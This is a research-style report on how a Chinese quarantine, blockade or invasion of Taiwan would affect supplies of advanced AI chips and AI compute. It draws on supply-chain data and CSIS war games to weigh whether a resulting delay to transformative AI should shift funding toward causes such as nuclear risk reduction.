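# War or blockade over Taiwan, the loss of advanced chips, and what a resulting delay to AI would mean for choosing causes

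## Taiwan, advanced chips and the argument to be tested

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy of 23.3 million people off the coast of mainland China. Its factories make nearly all of the processors used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. A war or a blockade could therefore cut the supply of AI chips to most of the world at once. One argument about priorities holds that a long enough stoppage might delay transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by years. Older dangers such as nuclear war would then have more time to cause harm, so donors and governments should perhaps spend more on them now.

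### The dispute over Taiwan's status

The Qing Empire ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895. After Japan lost the Second World War in 1945, the Republic of China (ROC), founded on the mainland in 1912, took control of the island. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war on the mainland and established the PRC, and the ROC government and its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), retreated to Taiwan. The PRC has never administered the island. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and first elected its president directly in 1996, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress.

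*The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), a white paper from China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, sets out Beijing's position that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and has never been a state. Beijing bases this claim partly on the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies said that Japan should restore Taiwan to China, and partly on the 1971 United Nations resolution that gave China's seat to the PRC. Its first choice is peaceful reunification, with a high degree of autonomy for the island afterwards, but it writes that "we will not renounce the use of force". It calls force a last resort against "separatist elements or external forces" that cross its red lines, which it does not define precisely.

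Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, says the ROC is already a sovereign and independent country and so does not need to declare independence. In his National Day speech of 10 October 2026 he said that Taiwan was open to exchanges "but will not accept subordination", according to *Taiwan won't give up freedom, Lai says; Beijing slams 'ulterior motives'* (2026). He left out his usual statement that neither side of the strait is subordinate to the other, but Taiwan's foreign ministry used it the next day, as Focus Taiwan's *中国、頼総統演説は「事実を顧みず」 外交部「客観的事実を正視せよ」* (2026) reported. The opposition KMT, which has the largest bloc in parliament, favours engagement with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. Taiwan's next presidential election is in January 2028.

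The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing on 1 January 1979. In the joint communiqué, it "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of one China, and Beijing cites this text as support for its one-China principle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains that Washington takes no position on who holds sovereignty over the island. All three governments can therefore support the "status quo" while meaning different things by it. Beijing means a Taiwan that belongs to China, Lai means a country that is already independent, and Washington means a Taiwan that is independent "de facto but not de jure", in the words of The Straits Times' *Trump-Xi summit leaves trail of doubts over US support for Taiwan*.

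Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in the same year, 1979. Under it the US supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but has no obligation to fight. For decades presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. President Donald Trump told reporters that when the Chinese leader Xi Jinping asked him in Beijing in May 2026, he answered, "I don't talk about that" (International Business Times UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*). On the same trip Trump said that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a good negotiating chip. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that policy had not changed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (deLisle,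 2026) describes the result as an "unstrategic ambiguity". Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September but did not discuss Taiwan in detail, according to *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). Anyone who estimates how large a war over Taiwan would be, or how near it would come to nuclear use, therefore has to guess whether the US would fight.

### From a design to a data centre

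The Nvidia H100, an AI processor released in 2022 at about $34,000, was produced the way nearly all frontier AI chips still are. Nvidia, like Google, Amazon and AMD, designs its chips but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of its chip factories, known as fabs, are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

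Inside the fab, machines build the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography prints each layer's pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. Between rounds of lithography, other machines deposit material and etch it away. The finished wafer carries many copies of the processor, which the manufacturer cuts apart into logic dies.

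The industry labels each generation of this process with a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest processes in volume production. Authors use different cutoffs (7, 5 or 3 nanometres), so two figures for "leading-edge" output may not cover the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, for instance, counts TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers.

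A logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, which mounts the die and the memory on a common base to form a working AI chip, a step called advanced packaging. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the H100 as having six memory stacks around the processor, five of which are used in the most common versions. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, so problems outside Taiwan can also hold up production.

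The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack in a data centre, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) estimates from customs data that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. US export controls have restricted Huawei from using TSMC, and its Ascend processors come from a separate manufacturing chain. They made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

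Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping. On the day exports stopped, up to four months' worth of chips would therefore be partly made, many of them in Taiwan.

Even if China seized the fabs intact, it could not run them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2023 article *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, because they need continuing access to technology and equipment from the US and its allies. Losing that access could therefore stop production even if the fabs were undamaged.

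### Why AI needs compute

Compute is the capacity to do arithmetic at scale, and its uses in AI include training models and running them. To train a model, developers repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that make it up, until its outputs fit the training data. For a large model, this takes weeks on many thousands of chips at once. Running the model also takes compute, since every answer requires a pass of arithmetic through the parameters for each fragment of text. The compute needed grows with the number of users and the length of the task.

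Outsiders tend to overlook the use of advanced chips for experiments. Researchers rarely know in advance which change to a training method will help, so they try many variants on smaller models before they commit to an expensive run. Direct measurements of this are scarce, but who gets to do the research provides indirect evidence. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study by Ahmed and Wahed of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. As deep learning rose, large technology firms and elite universities became more prominent in research at the expense of other universities, and Ahmed and Wahed name unequal access to computing as an important mechanism. Talent and money also shifted toward those firms and elite universities, so the study cannot show how much of the change was due to chips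 alone.

AI companies divide the same machines between training models, running them and doing experiments. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown. A company that could not buy new chips could still change how it used its existing ones, for example by serving fewer customers and training more.

It would also still have its old chips. The compute stock is everything already installed, and the compute flow is the capacity that new chips add in a given period. Analysts often measure both in H100-equivalents, which count a chip by its performance relative to the H100. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. A conflict over Taiwan would stop most of the flow, but chips already installed outside the island would keep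 running.

Epoch AI finds that the chip capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace, chips sold in the latest twelve months would make up about 60% of all the capacity ever sold. The existing stock is therefore large but mostly recent, and an industry used to more than doubling its purchases every year would have to rely on the chips it already had.

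### Quarantine, blockade, bombardment and invasion

China could act against Taiwan in several ways, some of which would not require firing a shot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, distinguishes a quarantine from a blockade by who leads the operation. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic in a particular area. The coast guard would inspect or restrict ships to assert that Beijing sets the terms for traffic to the island. CSIS notes that the purpose is not to seal Taiwan off completely, and China would want to avoid any gunfire. Beijing would maintain that the operation was neither a blockade nor a declaration of war, according to CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*.

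A blockade uses the threat of military force, and sometimes force itself, to stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would run it, with support from law enforcement vessels and a maritime militia. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), PLA writings treat armed strikes as an integral part of a blockade, but ASPI thinks China could also blockade Taiwan without them, for example by using its navy to close the major ports. Definitions also differ on how much traffic a blockade must stop, which matters to chip exporters. ASPI defines it as a complete halt, whereas CSIS requires only a significant reduction.

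Bombardment means striking the island with missiles, aircraft or artillery without landing troops. Invasion means landing troops to seize and hold territory. In practice, an invasion would also involve firing, unless Taiwan surrendered before the troops arrived.

These forms can overlap or lead to one another. A chapter from the Hoover Institution suggests that a blockade might start as customs inspections for contraband. Bombardment could accompany a blockade or prepare for a landing. For chip supply, the form of the action matters less than its effect on exports. A cut-off is the loss of most Taiwanese chip exports, whatever the cause. A blockade might cause one even without casualties, while a loose quarantine might not.

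### The argument in five premises

The argument is about cause weights. The weight of a cause, such as nuclear risk reduction, is the share of resources it deserves, given its expected value per unit spent across possible futures. The argument has five premises.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. A conflict over Taiwan is likely enough to matter. | Forecasts, intelligence assessments and deterrence arguments |
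| 2. It would stop most leading-edge chip output for a long time. | Production and trade records; War games; Past disruptions and new factories |
| 3. The loss would delay transformative AI by years. | Models of AI progress |
| 4. Some causes are worth more in the worlds that result. | Economic models; Strategy games and rivalry analysis; Nuclear risk reduction; Economic resilience |
| 5. Those worlds are probable enough, and open enough to present action, to change what funders should support now. | Decision analysis |

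The first three premises form a chain of conditional probabilities. The chance of a delayed world is the chance of a conflict, times the chance that a conflict brings a long cut-off, times the chance that a long cut-off delays transformative AI by years. With invented figures of 20%, 50% and 50%, the product is 5%, so the chance of a delay can be small even if each step is plausible.

Timing complicates the first link, because a conflict can delay transformative AI only if it happens before transformative AI arrives. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the risk of conflict is a constant 2% a year. Someone who expects transformative AI in two years should then put the chance of an earlier conflict at about 4%, and someone who expects it in twenty years should put it at about 33%. So people with short timelines have the least reason to expect a delay from conflict, even though a delay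 would upset their plans the most.

The fourth premise covers two reasons why work on nuclear risk might be worth more. A war over Taiwan could itself turn nuclear, and a slower arrival of AI would leave more years in which a nuclear war could start from any cause. Only the second reason depends on the delay, so counting the first as a consequence of the delay would make the argument look stronger than it is.

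The fifth premise also depends on more than probability. If a cause becomes more valuable after a cut-off, but funders could move their money to it then with little loss, they have no reason to move it today. The argument can therefore only support moving money now to work that takes years to produce results or has to be in place before the crisis.

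## Production and trade records: what depends on Taiwan

An AI chip can pass through Taiwan for fabrication, packaging or assembly into a server. The island's share differs at each step, and losing any one of them can delay the finished product, so a processor fabricated in Arizona can still depend on Taiwan.

### Taiwan's share at each step

TSMC has the "vast majority" of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan's share was only slightly smaller in 2025, because TSMC's only comparable fab abroad, its first in Arizona, was still increasing its output. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which all rely on TSMC, supplied about 96% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted in 2025, and Huawei supplied the rest. The count leaves out smaller designers such as Cambricon, Tesla and Groq.

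Packaging is even more concentrated. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It first joins the processor and memory on a layer of silicon, then mounts that assembly on a base that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity and does all its advanced packaging in Taiwan, according to *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*, an article in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera that draws on CNBC's reporting. TSMC passes some of this work to other firms when its own lines are full, but the largest of them, ASE, is also Taiwanese.

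Trade figures give a rougher picture of the third step. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports in the customs category that includes AI servers rose 93.5% in 2025, to $238.6 billion. Exports in the category that includes chips rose 23.4%, to $276.7 billion. Both categories include more than AI hardware, and both totals include the value of imported parts such as South Korean memory. Still, the near-doubling of the first category suggests that many AI chips now leave Taiwan inside servers, so a blockade would stop shipments of assembled machines as well as separate chips.

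### What "90 per cent" measures

The claim that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's advanced chips usually goes back to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body. They put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres at 92% in 2019, and South Korea's at 8%. Their 2024 report, using the same cut-off, put the shares for 2022 at 69% and 31%. A 90% figure quoted today may therefore be a capacity figure for 2019.

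Capacity is what factories could make if they ran full. Output also depends on how many orders they have and on yield, the fraction of chips that work. Samsung has struggled with both in its newest processes, so Taiwan's share of working advanced chips was probably higher than its share of capacity. By revenue, the research firm TrendForce put TSMC at about 70% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2025, but that total includes old processes and leaves out most of what Intel makes for itself.

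Shares of the AI chip market also depend on the unit used. Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 imply that Huawei accounted for 3.4% of the computing capacity sold but about 7% of the chips, because each of its processors is weaker than Nvidia's newest. The figure of roughly 6% in the previous section lies between the two.

Exposure to a cut-off depends on the share of finished AI computing capacity that needs at least one step in Taiwan, which none of these figures measures directly. In 2025 that share was about 96% of the capacity Epoch AI counted, and possibly more, since some of Huawei's chips also contained dies from TSMC.

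### Capacity outside Taiwan

The table lists the main producers that could keep making advanced logic chips if Taiwan's output stopped, along with TSMC's plant in Japan, which makes older types of chip. The Arizona entry is from July 2026. The others are based on company announcements or press reports available by early 2026.

| Producer and place | Most advanced process | Status and plans |
|---|---|---|
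| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm | First fab increasing output; equipment due to enter the second in late 2026 and the third in September 2027 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | 12 nm | In production since the end of 2024; second fab planned for more advanced processes |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm | Began 2 nm production in late 2025; a plant in Taylor, Texas, planned to start in 2026 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, comparable to 2 nm by Intel's account | New fab opened in October 2025, mainly for Intel's own processors |
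| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | None in volume production | Made 2 nm prototypes in July 2025; aims for volume production in 2027 |
| SMIC, China | 7 nm | Makes processors for Huawei; reportedly planned to double 7 nm capacity in 2026 |

TSMC's Arizona site matters most for AI, because it uses the company's own process and already makes Nvidia's designs. Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the site's first fab now contributes to TSMC's profits and that site preparation for a fourth has begun. TSMC told investors in April 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would be in Arizona once the complex was complete. It had committed to six fabs and two packaging plants there. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* relays a report that it now plans twelve fabs and four packaging plants, but TSMC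 has not confirmed this.

Little of this will help before 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected TSMC's planned investment of $52–56 billion in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs, but they could not simply take over Nvidia's orders. Each foundry's process has its own design rules, so a chip designed for TSMC needs substantial redesign before another company can make it. According to Stratechery, getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. Samsung and Intel also have existing customers and products, and would have to decide whose chips to stop making. Their capacity would therefore help more a few years into a cut-off than in the first few months.

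The Kumamoto plant makes chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment, and its process is too old for frontier AI processors. Rapidus has yet to show that it can make its prototypes in quantity. SMIC makes AI processors in quantity, but it has no extreme ultraviolet machines and must use older lithography. That requires extra steps for the finest patterns, which tends to raise costs and lower yields.

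### The trip from Arizona to Taiwan

In July 2026 TSMC's Arizona fab made some of its first processors for Nvidia's GB300, the later version of the Blackwell generation. The dies were then flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. Earlier that month James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, described the same reliance on Taiwan for packaging Blackwell chips generally. At the start of a blockade, the Arizona fab could keep working, but there would be nowhere suitable to package its AI dies.

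The trip to Taiwan for packaging is due to end between 2028 and 2029. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said in 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS packaging and 3D chip stacking running in Arizona by 2029, according to *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building its own plant in the state and planned to start production in early 2028. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two companies signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in Arizona together.

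Whether 2028 or 2029 is the better date depends on which part of the packaging Amkor does. CoWoS first joins processor and memory on silicon, then mounts the assembly on a base. UDN reports that Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, will help build lines for the second stage. If Amkor does only that stage for AI chips, the first would remain in Taiwan until TSMC opens its own plant. Both dates are company targets for starting work, and packaging most of Arizona's output would take longer.

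Intel might be able to package some of the chips that Taiwan no longer could. It already does important parts of its advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon, and La Tercera reports that companies including Amazon and Cisco are using or considering its services. But Intel has its own packaging technology, so a chip laid out for CoWoS would probably need changes first. In an emergency, Nvidia and Intel would have strong reasons to make those changes quickly. Two of the largest unknowns in any estimate of the surviving chip supply are how many months the changes would take and how many chips Intel could then package.

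### What foreign plants need from Taiwan

Foreign fabs depend on Taiwan most clearly for packaging, but they also need people, materials and know-how from the island. TSMC develops its newest processes in Taiwan and brings them into volume production there before transferring them abroad. Colleagues in Taiwan have often already solved problems that are new to engineers in Arizona. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 people then working at TSMC Arizona had come from Taiwan. Staff already in Arizona could keep the fab running during a conflict, but TSMC would find it much harder to transfer the next process if its developers were under blockade.

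Even some basic materials come from Taiwan. Wei said in a January 2025 speech that chemicals cost about five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, so TSMC had shipped sulphuric acid to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona. Other countries make sulphuric acid, so this kind of dependence reflects price, and Taiwan's supply could probably be replaced. Changing supplier still takes time, because a fab has to check that each new batch is pure enough not to ruin wafers.

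Servers depend on Taiwanese companies as well as on factories in Taiwan. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which assemble many of the world's AI servers, are all Taiwanese. They are building factories in the US that should reach large volumes later this decade, according to Tom's Hardware. Servers also contain many older chips, such as power controllers. The International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* lists the foundries UMC, Vanguard and PSMC as well as TSMC, and these three make older kinds of chip. Substitutes for these chips are easier to find than for a leading-edge processor, because UMC has fabs outside Taiwan and other countries make similar chips, but a missing power controller can still delay a finished server.

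It is hard to judge from peacetime records how much these needs would slow foreign production. The records show what firms buy from Taiwan when it is cheap and available, so they overstate what firms need. They may also omit small items that firms overlook until supplies run out.

### The stock and flow of AI compute

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% confidence intervals mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

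Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate how much new chips add to the capacity to run agents, and how much of it would be lost without them.

By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. A cut-off at that date would therefore have left 4 to 8 million sold but not yet running, and the compute in use could have kept growing for three to six months. Some of those chips might have been stuck in Taiwan, though, because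 Nvidia can record a sale when chips go to a server maker, and many server makers have factories there.

The largest AI companies used only part of this stock. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably had less than half of the world's operating compute. If the supply of chips from Taiwan were cut off, a leading developer could therefore keep adding compute for a while by renting or buying capacity from other users.

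Epoch AI's estimates of the flow of new AI chips add up to 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2025. The fourth-quarter total was about 4.5 million, of which Nvidia supplied 2.96 million and Google 976,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that these quarterly additions have doubled every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. An earlier analysis found faster growth, 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), because it included the 2023 surge.

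If sales grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from the end of 2025, about 9 million H100-equivalents were sold in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total ever sold to about 42 million. This is an extrapolation, but Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips support it. They came to 2 million H100-equivalents that quarter, which would be 22% of the 9 million, close to Google's share in late 2025.

### How much of the flow would survive

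If nothing could leave Taiwan and chips still needing work there were lost, Huawei would be the only designer tracked by Epoch AI whose manufacturing chain could continue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The total flow that year was about 14 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share was between 3% and 4.5%.

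Some of that output would also have been lost, because Huawei obtained dies from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory until the US tightened its export controls. The US Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was only 200,000 Ascend chips, far below private analysts' estimates. You and colleagues suggest that the department's figure may count only chips made entirely within China. Those 200,000 chips would amount to about 0.5% to 1% of the world's flow, depending on the models.

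Huawei's share was probably no higher in 2026. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip that year, or roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the world would add around 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei's chips would be a little over 1% of that.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that 1% to 5% of the flow of AI chips would survive the first year of a complete cut-off. The top of the range leaves some room for designers that Epoch AI does not track, including Cambricon in China and companies that use Samsung. At late-2026 rates, new chips would add about 1% to 4% a year to the existing stock, which had been on course to nearly double. Most of the surviving chips would be Huawei's, so developers outside China would receive very few.

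The range could be wrong in either direction. Chinese production is the hardest part of the industry to observe from outside. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its data on AI computing clusters as lower bounds, partly because information about China's computing infrastructure is so limited. The true share could be above 5% if SMIC expanded faster than outsiders think, and well above 5% if Intel or Amkor found a way to package Arizona's dies within months. If Arizona made 10% of the world's AI dies (an invented figure), packaging them all in America would add 10 percentage points. A shortage of memory in China or of Taiwanese parts abroad could instead push the share below 1%.

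The estimate will also become outdated if TSMC and Amkor keep to their schedules, because from 2028 or 2029 part of Arizona's output could be made into finished AI chips without leaving the United States. A cut-off in 2030 would then leave a larger share of the flow intact than one in 2027. How much larger would depend on how much packaging capacity the two companies had built by then.

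## War games: what a quarantine, blockade or invasion does to chip supply

The estimate that only 1% to 5% of new AI chips would survive a cut-off assumes that nothing can leave Taiwan. A conflict might stop exports entirely, interrupt them for a few weeks or allow many of them to continue, depending on what China did and who came to Taiwan's aid. There is no close historical precedent, so much of the public evidence comes from war games.

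### How an analytic war game works

In an analytic war game, teams make decisions for the governments involved. Each turn, they assign ships, aircraft and missiles to tasks, and the organisers apply written rules to work out what sinks, what gets through and what runs out. The next turn starts from those results.

The two main unclassified series of war games on Taiwan come from CSIS. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, their rules draw on comparable past operations and on the probability that a given weapon hits its target. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), the report on the blockade games, gives a single interceptor fired from a destroyer a 70% chance of stopping an older cruise missile. If the destroyer fires two, the missile has a 9% chance of getting past both. The rules for damage to cargo ships come partly from the "Tanker War" of 1980–1988 between Iran and Iraq, when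 269 hits by one type of missile sank about 8% of the ships struck and left about 28% not worth repairing.

The organisers then change an assumption, such as whether Japan lets US aircraft fight from its bases, and run the game again. Comparing the results is the most useful part of a series because it shows which assumptions matter.

The war games do not show how likely each outcome is. CSIS chose its scenarios to cover a range of possibilities, so a side's winning most of them does not mean it would probably win a real war. CSIS also told players in the blockade games, none of whom came from China, to make the most effective moves they could rather than guess what the real governments would do.

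### The invasion games of 2023

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports 24 runs of a war game in which China lands forces on Taiwan in 2026. Most games covered three to four weeks of fighting. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and Taiwan kept its autonomy. The US and its allies lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of military personnel, and China also lost heavily. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) lists outcomes ranging from a quick Chinese defeat through stalemate to a Chinese victory.

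CSIS assumed American intervention in nearly all the runs. In August 2022, Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* reported that CSIS planned 22 versions of the game, with Taiwan fighting alone in only one. The South China Morning Post reported that CSIS also warned that the US could not just send weapons, as it has to Ukraine, but would have to join the fighting quickly. The finding that an invasion usually fails is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the US stayed out.

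Who wins a war over Taiwan may matter less for chip supply than for the island's independence. CSIS found that even a successful defence left Taiwan's economy devastated, so a failed invasion could still cut off chips for a long time. A war game that ends after a month cannot show how long the fabs would stay shut afterwards.

### The blockade games of 2025

The blockade series is more informative about chips because CSIS followed Taiwan's fuel, electricity and industry week by week. CSIS ran 26 games set in 2028. In all of them, China declares a zone around Taiwan where ships must submit to inspection, most commercial shipping stops, and Taiwan resists. The games exclude nuclear weapons, which CSIS studied in a separate series.

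In 21 of the games, which CSIS staff played themselves, CSIS fixed how far each side would go and simulated 20 weeks. China's options, in order of escalation, were boarding by the coast guard, submarines and mines, open attacks at sea, and a wider war with strikes on Taiwan and US bases. Taiwan could stay in its own waters or fight across the whole zone. The US could stay out, join the fighting at sea, or also strike the Chinese mainland.

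Outside experts played the other five games, which had no limits on escalation but covered only three to five weeks. Two ended in general war, in which American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan.

Simulated deaths rose steeply with escalation. In the game where Taiwan alone faced Chinese submarines and mines, 2,256 people died on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's. In an unrestricted war, the US-led coalition had 20,529 deaths and China had 13,515, not counting deaths on land. In a game between these extremes, the US and China fought only in international waters. The US lost 25 warships and 206 fighter aircraft, and China lost 684 fighters and all 40 of its operational submarines. About 11% of the 1,884 cargo ships that set out for Taiwan did not survive.

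### Fuel, electricity and the fabs

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. Cancian puts its reserves at 12 days of natural gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* gives less precise figures of under two months for coal and gas and six months for crude oil. The oil reserve helps less than its size suggests, because Taiwan normally uses only about 1% of its oil to generate electricity.

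As a baseline, CSIS calculated what would happen if nothing got through. In week 3 the gas runs out and electricity falls to 73% of normal. Coal lasts until week 9, somewhat longer than 45 days, probably because power stations in the model can take the coal that industry would have used. Electricity then falls to 24%, and to 17% when the oil runs out in week 21.

The effect on fabs depends on who gets the remaining electricity. CSIS assumed the government would protect chip and electronics factories at the expense of other industry. In its model, when Taiwan's electricity falls to 40% of normal, these factories still get 56% of their usual power. At 20% of normal, they get only 8%, and nearly all production stops. Under these rules, fabs close in the ninth week of a total blockade.

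With two more weeks of stored fuel and strict rationing, chip production would not fall by half until week 12, and most of the economy would shut down by week 18. With less coal, more gas and no nuclear power, which is where Taiwan's energy plans are heading, the same point would come in week 7. CSIS's base case assumed that Taiwan's last nuclear plant was still running. Taiwan closed it in May 2025, losing about 6% of its generating capacity, so the base case's eight weeks is probably a little too long unless something has replaced that capacity.

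In the games, some ships got through. The table shows selected results and what they would mean for the fabs under CSIS's rules for allocating electricity. It gives electricity as a share of demand or of its normal level.

| China's action | Response | Electricity | Power for fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding by coast guard | Taiwan stays in its own waters | Below 50% from week 9 | Cuts likely after week 9 |
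| Boarding by coast guard | Taiwan's navy and air force fight | Lowest point 61%; normal by week 14 | Protected |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | About 80% for six weeks; one-third by week 10 | Probably under half of normal by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | US joins at sea | 100% from week 7 | Protected |
| Open attacks at sea | US joins at sea | About 80% for 13 weeks, then 100% | Protected |
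| Wider war | Taiwan fights alone | 24% from week 8 | Nearly all production stops |
| Wider war, with strikes on the power grid | US joins at sea | Zero in week 5, then 10% or less | Production stops |

The good outcomes required both open sea lanes and a working power grid. Once China used its armed forces, Taiwan could not keep its sea lanes open for long without American help. In the last game in the table, China bombed the power grid, and the island remained almost without electricity even though cargo imports returned to normal by week 11.

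That last result depends heavily on two numbers that no one can measure in peacetime, which are how much damage each ton of Chinese munitions does to the grid and how fast Taiwan repairs it. When CSIS ran the game again with half the damage per ton and twice the repair speed, electricity no longer shut down completely. It fell no lower than 47% and was back to 100% by week 20.

The projected fall to 20% of normal electricity comes from CSIS's separate analysis of an airlift, although Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) presents it as a conclusion of the war games. The analysis found that an airlift could keep the population alive if China did not attack the aircraft, but could not bring in enough fuel to keep industry open.

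### Getting chips off the island

A fab with full power may still be unable to deliver chips. Cancian lists three conditions for chip production to continue in a blockade. The fabs need priority for electricity and water, aircraft must be able to carry the finished chips out, and someone must fly in hazardous chemicals and gases. The games assume the first condition and do not test whether chip exporters could find flights. Their electricity figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on chip exports than to a forecast.

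A quarantine could stop chip exports while the fabs kept running. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagine one in 2027. China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan and demands that arriving aircraft land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou on the mainland. Insurers warn their clients to stay away, and most air cargo companies suspend service. Xi assures the chipmakers' main suppliers and customers that shipments to and from the fabs are safe. Chip exports then depend on whether pilots, airlines and insurers believe him.

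China would have a reason to make an exception for chips, because its factories put Taiwanese chips into products worth far more than the chips themselves. In CSIS's war games in which China boards ships, trade across the strait continues as normal. Chinese buyers might then keep receiving chips that American buyers could not get, though existing US export controls would limit how many of these were advanced AI processors.

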